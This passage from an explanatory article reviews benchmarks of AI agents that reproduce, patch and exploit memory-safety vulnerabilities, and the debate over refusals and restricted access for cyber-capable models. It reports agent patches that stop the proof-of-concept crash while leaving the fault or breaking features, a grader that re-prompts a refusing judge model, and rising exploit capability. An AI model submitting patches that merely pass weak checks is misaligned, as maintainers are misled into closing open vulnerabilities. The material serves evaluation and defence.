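The scores also depend on how the bugs were selected. A bug entered the benchmark only if an agent could reproduce it, which excluded about 445 of the 734 candidates that compiled. An automatic check does need a working PoC, and the exploiter could use one from the bug report, while the tested agents had to write their own. Still, the set leans towards well-documented bugs, and 115 of the 200 come from four projects, so an 18% success rate here does not mean that agents could reproduce 18% of all CVEs.

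Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SEC-bench covers only memory errors in C and C++. A missing password check in a web application, for example, would not trigger a memory sanitizer. In their conference slides, they propose extending the benchmark to Java, Python and Rust. In December 2025 they added bugs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects. The patching set now has 300 tasks, all still in C and C++.

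As on SWE-bench, models may have memorized the public fixes. Lee and colleagues tested for this with 15 bugs from before each model's training cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o patched 5 of the older bugs and 6 of the newer ones, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.27). With 15 bugs in each group, though, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked for memorization by comparing agents' patches on the 300 tasks with the developers' patches. Its similarity score ignores comments and the wording of messages, and considers the structure of the code around the edit. On average, 25% of the patches from three newer agents were nearly the same as the developers'. When the underlying models saw only the faulty code and had no tools, the figure was 11%. Some of these matches are probably not memorized, because a bug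 such as a missing length check has few natural fixes, and an agent that understands the code may well write the same one.

### Patches that only stop the crash

A more serious problem is that a patch can pass SEC-bench's check and still be wrong. Shen and colleagues give the example of CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. mruby compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions and then executes them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, a wrong constant in the compiler left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that executes the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory out of bounds.

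The developers corrected the constant. The agent instead made the program check, at the point of the crash, that the value is an array. This stops the PoC, but a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an illegal read. And if the first argument is an array, the program treats it as the whole argument list and silently computes the wrong result.

The most direct evidence on how common such patches are comes from *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used SEC-bench's original 200 instances. The repair tool makes small changes to a PoC until it has one version that crashes and another that runs safely through the same code, then compares the program's variables in the two runs. In one mruby bug, 62 arguments were safe and 63 reached the end of the available memory, which gave the agent the limit to enforce.

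Two reviewers read every passing patch from ContraFix and from a rival tool, AgenticRepair (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026). AgenticRepair uses three agents to study the code, the crash and the project's history before a fourth writes the patch.

| Tool and model | Passed SEC-bench's check | Correct | Incomplete | Broke valid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix, GPT-5-mini | 184 of 200 | 107 (58.2%) | 44 (23.9%) | 33 (17.9%) |
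| AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 | 150 of 200 | 47 (31.3%) | 22 (14.7%) | 81 (54.0%) |

One of the harmful patches was ContraFix's patch for OpenJPEG, an image library. In one image format, the header gives the width, height and maximum pixel value, on one line or several. The patch rejected every file that did not have all three on one line. Liu and colleagues were judging their own tool against a competitor, but the reviewers did not know which tool had written which patch, and they agreed on 84.8% of the labels before discussing them.

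Shen and colleagues built their own benchmark, PatchBench, to catch these errors automatically. They chose bugs whose fix lies away from the crash, moved them into newer versions of the projects, and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. A patch must prevent the crashes caused by additional inputs that a fuzzer generated from the PoC, give the same output as a correctly fixed program on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

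On its 213 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of cases but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. Across 11 agents the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%, so checking only the PoC inflated scores by a factor of 1.83. Checking only the PoC also changed the ranking, much as HumanEval's weak tests had. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2% against 77.9%) but solved slightly fewer tasks (42.3% against 44.1%).

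The factor of 1.83 may be too high for SEC-bench, where the developers' fix lies on the call stack in about two thirds of the tasks. But some bad patches also pass the stricter checks. Through manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed left part of the underlying fault unfixed.

Running a project's existing tests would help, but not enough. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) took three repair tools' patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, then ran the new tests that developers had written alongside their own fixes. Over 40% failed. In PHP, for example, `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 but crashed. A generated patch replaced the crash with an error message, but the developers' test expected the ten numbers. That patch closes the security hole, so the 40% includes patches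 that are safe but break a feature.

Other patches leave the vulnerability exploitable. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks each patch after a repair tool has accepted it. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the system bypassed the accepted patch in 41% of runs.

Lee and colleagues defend sanitizers as a deterministic check and note that the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used them in a similar way. This argument is stronger for PoCs than for patches, but even for PoCs, the successor benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), adds an LLM judge to the automatic runs.

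### Scores in 2026

Later systems have surpassed the 2025 scores on SEC-bench's patching task. Fu and colleagues patched 220 of the 300 tasks (73%) by July 2026, and in September Shen and colleagues reported 97.3% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The patching task is almost solved by the benchmark's original check.

Stricter tests give a different picture. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has 60 PoC tasks and 56 patching tasks, drawn from newer OSS-Fuzz bugs. *SecProbe* (2026) has 353 tasks in which an agent must identify a vulnerability and repair it. GPT-5.6 Sol has taken all four tests:

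| Test | Agent's task | Check | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Patch a bug, given a PoC | The PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer | 97.3% |
| CyberBench | Write PoCs and, separately, patch bugs | The PoC crashes only the unfixed program; the patch stops the PoC and matches the developers' fix on hidden inputs | 76.3% |
| PatchBench | Patch a bug, given a PoC | More crashing inputs, harmless inputs and project tests | 59.2% |
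| SecProbe | Find and repair a bug | Strict functional and security checks | 25.2% |

The tests use different bugs and scaffolds, so the checks account for only part of the spread in results. PatchBench gives the cleanest comparison because its 97.2% and 59.2% figures come from the same patches.

The best CyberBench score in November 2026 was 80.4%, from a model called Wonder, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%. Even if Wonder passed every patching task, it would need about 60% on the PoC tasks to reach that score. The best agent of 2025 scored 18% on SEC-bench with a bug description and a crash report, and CyberBench's PoC tasks provide neither, so language models have evidently overcome their difficulty with writing inputs byte by byte.

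OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, tested the whole sequence on 51 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 and fixed 42 of those, or 82% of the total. Success in any of three attempts counted, so the result is not comparable with a score from a single run.

Systems built for the contest have not kept their lead. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose Codex solved 59.2% of PatchBench, while Buttercup and RoboDuck, two of the contest's top three entrants, solved 42.7% and 29.6%. Atlantis, the other top entrant, solved 48.4%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of its shortfall to fixed procedures designed for weaker models, such as a rule in one component that limits each patch to a single function. Agentless's fixed procedure similarly lost its advantage in ordinary software repair.

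Low scores on these tests don't always mean low ability, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures and some providers' models refuse security tasks even in an authorized test. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1% on CyberBench, while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3%. Refusals may account for some of that gap.

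## SEC-bench Pro and the dual use of agents that find vulnerabilities

SEC-bench's published tests give the agent a sanitizer report, which someone hunting for a new vulnerability doesn't have. In May 2026, Hwiwon Lee, Jiawei Liu and four colleagues, including Zhang, released *SEC-bench Pro*, which omits the report and tests agents on larger, more complex programs. The first version has 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript. A July revision added Linux kernel bugs, bringing the total to 344.

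### Hunting for bugs in a browser engine

A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so a flaw in its JavaScript engine can let a malicious page take control of the computer. These flaws are also hard to trigger. To run code faster, an engine compiles frequently used code on the assumption that its data will stay the same type, for example that a variable will always hold a whole number. Many vulnerabilities appear only when the engine has compiled the code in a certain way and that assumption then fails. Google had paid $1,540,750 in rewards for reports of 86 of the 103 V8 bugs, an average of about $17,900 each.

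The researchers built the benchmark much as they had built SEC-bench, using coding agents to reconstruct the old version of each program, but they included only bugs whose reports already had a PoC.

The tested agent has 90 minutes per bug. It receives the old source code, a working build, the paths of the relevant source files, the permitted settings, the general type of vulnerability and the kind of error to expect. It doesn't receive the bug report, the original PoC, the crash trace or the fix. It may write any number of PoCs and solves the task if one triggers the right bug.

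SEC-bench Pro calls its task bug hunting, and the task is closer to that than SEC-bench's was. But someone hunting for bugs in practice doesn't know which files contain a vulnerability, or whether there is one. A high score on SEC-bench Pro shows that an agent can find a flaw in a small area that someone has already marked.

CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from another group, gives the agent more help by supplying a written description of the bug and a small test program that passes input straight to one part of the software. GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% on CyberGym, according to a table in The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. In the May runs of *SEC-bench Pro*, the same model solved 32.0% of the V8 bugs and 23.8% of the SpiderMonkey bugs. The two benchmarks also use different software, so the lack of this help in *SEC-bench Pro*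 probably explains only part of the drop.

### Deciding which crashes count

Suppose a PoC makes the unpatched V8 write outside its sandbox, an area of memory meant to contain the damage from bugs. The patched V8 detects the bad access and shuts down with a safety message, so the fix works but the program still stops abnormally. A grader that requires a clean run after the patch would reject this PoC, although it triggered the right bug. Accepting any crash would avoid that error, but would also pass a PoC that crashed an unrelated part of V8.

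SEC-bench Pro therefore runs each PoC on three builds: the vulnerable version, the same version with the fix, and the latest release. An LLM judge then reads the PoC and the output of all three runs. It accepts the PoC if the first crash matches the expected type of bug in the expected source files and the other two runs don't contradict this. If the vulnerable build exits normally, the PoC always fails, so an agent can't succeed by printing a fake crash message.

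The results depend heavily on the grader. For GPT-5.5 on V8, counting any crash gives 58 solves, requiring a clean run after the patch gives 18, and the judge gives 49. The clean-run rule missed at least 31 of the judge's 49. It also accepted some bad PoCs. In the May runs, it accepted 10 of GPT-5.4's V8 solves, two of which the judge rejected. In one, V8 had caught the bad memory access and reported it as harmless. In the other, the crash came from the wrong source file.

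These comparisons treat the judge's verdicts as correct, so they show little about how often the judge is wrong. However, the researchers also reviewed the logs of GPT-5.4's 33 accepted V8 solves.

Another limitation of the judge is that its score can understate how many real flaws an agent finds. SEC-bench Pro criticises CyberGym because an agent that finds a different, real vulnerability in the old code can fail the test. SEC-bench Pro's own judge can recognise such a case from the output, but it still marks a crash outside the target files as a failure. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since each task needs one answer.

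### What the agents solved

In the July revision, GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the 344 bugs, or about 201. Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on many of the bugs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solved under 4%.

The May runs used older models, but they show how differently two leading agents approached the same task. The last column is the total spending in each row divided by the number of solves.

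| Target | Model and scaffold | Solved | PoCs written | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | GPT-5.4, Codex | 33 of 103 (32.0%) | 82 | $31 |
| V8 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 22 of 103 (21.4%) | 1,646 | $84 |
| V8 | Kimi-K2.6, OpenCode | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 314 | $59 |
| SpiderMonkey | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 31 of 80 (38.8%) | 3,882 | $39 |
| SpiderMonkey | GPT-5.4, Codex | 19 of 80 (23.8%) | 53 | $35 |

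Codex tested its ideas privately and submitted a PoC only when it was fairly sure, while Claude Code submitted almost everything it tried. Codex's caution hurt it most on SpiderMonkey, where it submitted nothing for 18 of the 20 bugs that only Claude Code solved. In one case, Codex had found the unsafe memory write but concluded that the permitted settings made it unreachable. Claude Code reached it with its 38th PoC. On V8, Claude Code submitted 329 PoCs for the 17 bugs that only Codex solved, and 86% of them didn't make the program crash or report an error.

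Since the two agents succeeded on different bugs, running both covered 39 of the V8 bugs and 39 of the SpiderMonkey bugs. Attackers and defenders can both combine agents this way, and a second run is cheap at these prices. Solving a bug cost far less than the average reward Google had paid, though the human bug hunters had to find the right files themselves.

Failed runs took longer than successful ones, averaging 77.5 minutes compared with 29.1 for Claude Code on V8. The researchers conclude that long exploration is a sign of failure. Failed runs would be longer even if every additional minute helped, though, because an agent can stop as soon as it has a working PoC and harder bugs take longer.

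Scores rose when agents could look up fixes online, because every bug in the benchmark has a public report and fix. The researchers caution that these runs were not a matched comparison with the main ones, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A score from a test with open internet access may partly measure how well the agent searches. Even without internet access, a model can still use any fixes it has memorized.

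### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI published scores for three generations of its models in *Daybreak* (2026) in June, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July, and *GPT-6 Astra* in September. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) specifies that the July scores are for the May version of the benchmark, without the Linux bugs, and one attempt per bug. The other two announcements don't identify the version.

| Announcement | Version | Scores |
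|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | not stated | GPT-5.5-Cyber 69.8%, GPT-5.5 63.1% |
| July 2026 | 183 bugs, no Linux | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 74.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 71.2%, GPT-5.6 Terra 57.7%, GPT-5.6 Luna 48.9%, GPT-5.5 45.8% |
| September 2026 | not stated | GPT-6 Astra 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1% |

GPT-5.5's score fell from 63.1% in June to 45.8% in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 71.2% in July to 79.1% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain either change. SEC-bench Pro reports 58.4% for GPT-5.5 on the larger set. The setup can evidently shift a score by 17 points, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared. Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 25 points in the July row, and GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by 6 in the September row. Comparing GPT-5.5's 45.8% in July with Astra's 85.4% in September would exaggerate the progress.

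The "Ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default. It added only three points to Sol's score, although running several agents also produced results sooner.

### From a crash to an exploit

A PoC lets a maintainer confirm that a bug is real, but it also gives an attacker a starting point for an exploit. The attacker still has to turn a crash into control of the program, and the difficulty of that step varies.

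ExploitGym measures this step with 869 challenges based on known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. As OpenAI describes it, the agent receives a description of the bug and a PoC that already triggers it, so it begins roughly where SEC-bench Pro ends. It then has to run its own code on a restricted remote system and retrieve a secret string. Another agent checks that the first agent used the intended vulnerability, and there is no credit for partial progress.

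OpenAI reported that in June GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals that refuses fewer requests, produced working exploits in 39.5% of ExploitGym cases, starting from a PoC in each. Some failures on this benchmark come from the time limit. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit.

Based on such results, OpenAI concluded in July that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders therefore had an opportunity to fix their software before attackers exploited it, although OpenAI warned that this opportunity might narrow.

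The gap narrowed quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym in September, compared with 30.3% for Sol in the same announcement. That gain was moderate, but others were larger. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security lab Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% on its long attack scenarios, up from 27% for Sol. OpenAI also reports that experts who tested Astra without its production safeguards found that it could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to run code in hardened browsers. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework.

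### Refusals and restricted access

The evaluation of SEC-bench Pro uncovered three vulnerabilities, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty. The researchers were looking for flaws to measure agents, but an attacker who ran the same agents could have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

Model providers try to prevent this with safeguards, which also kept newer Claude models out of the study. If a judge model refuses to assess a PoC, the grading software repeats the request and explains that the task is an authorized benchmark. When outside researchers can't test the strongest models, the public depends on the companies' own scores, and OpenAI measures its models' cyber abilities with the safeguards reduced.

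OpenAI's case for broad access is that attackers and defenders need the same abilities. A defender has to find and reproduce a flaw before building a reliable fix. OpenAI argues that if safeguards block too much, defenders lose their tools while criminals turn to other models, including open ones. The open-weight results on SEC-bench Pro weaken the claim about criminals switching models. If freely available models solve under 4% of the bugs and a leading commercial model solves 58.4%, an attacker without access to the commercial model is at a real disadvantage, though only until open models catch up.

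For now, OpenAI has set tighter limits for most users. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security flaws and write patches, but it won't create proof-of-concept (PoC) exploits. This also hinders defenders. AnyPoC, for example, couldn't work with a model that won't write PoCs.

Zhang also worked on PurpCode, a 2025 project with other Illinois researchers that trains coding models to write secure code and refuse malicious requests. The model first learns explicit safety rules to refer to while it reasons. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe answers while keeping the model useful for ordinary work.

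Training of this kind works best when a request reveals its purpose, as a request to write software that steals passwords does. But a maintainer and an attacker could ask for a PoC in the same words, so the model would need information about who is asking.

OpenAI tries to get that information through identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations in its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer external filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of an internal set of requests for advanced attack techniques, while Sol complied with 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. Blue membership may help a great deal with everyday defence, but getting help with the most sensitive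 work depends almost entirely on admission to Red.

*SEC-bench Pro* doesn't discuss misuse, who should have access to agents that find vulnerabilities, or how to disclose the flaws they find. Zhang and his colleagues present the benchmark as a way to measure progress in software security. Its contents pose a limited risk, since they come from public reports that already had a PoC and a fix, but that doesn't settle who should be able to use the agents that score well on it. PurpCode implies that its creators want coding models to refuse some requests, but it doesn't amount to a policy on access.

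### Finding faster than fixing

The defensive case assumes that someone repairs the flaws that agents find. In June, OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had historically been finding vulnerabilities but was now patching them. Its first five-day effort with several open-source projects found hundreds of issues for review and led to dozens of merged patches, with more in progress.

Few people are responsible for this work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. These developers also receive many false reports from AI tools, so security researchers in OpenAI's programme check the findings and patches before passing them on.

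OpenAI also reported that reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and that automatic checks had counted over 500,000 more. The company doesn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't tell whether the backlog is shrinking. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends for clearing that backlog.

By August, OpenAI was adding to the queue itself. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two vulnerabilities in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape the engine's sandbox, and Google fixed the one that received a CVE number. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges, and it was still working with partners to disclose and repair them.

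Agents can also write patches, and faster than people can. But PatchBench showed that many of their patches stop the crash and still fail stricter checks. If maintainers accept such patches without careful review, they may close a report without fixing the vulnerability. Careful review takes time, which maintainers are already short of.

Even a correct patch protects only the users who install it, and it also shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests how much a model can do with that information. For each of 41 old V8 vulnerabilities, the agent receives the fix and a short description, but no PoC, and earns points for each step towards running its own code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards, scored 100%. To limit the effect of memorization, the company also assembled a set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, and GPT-5.6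 Sol, released in July, scored 5.5%.
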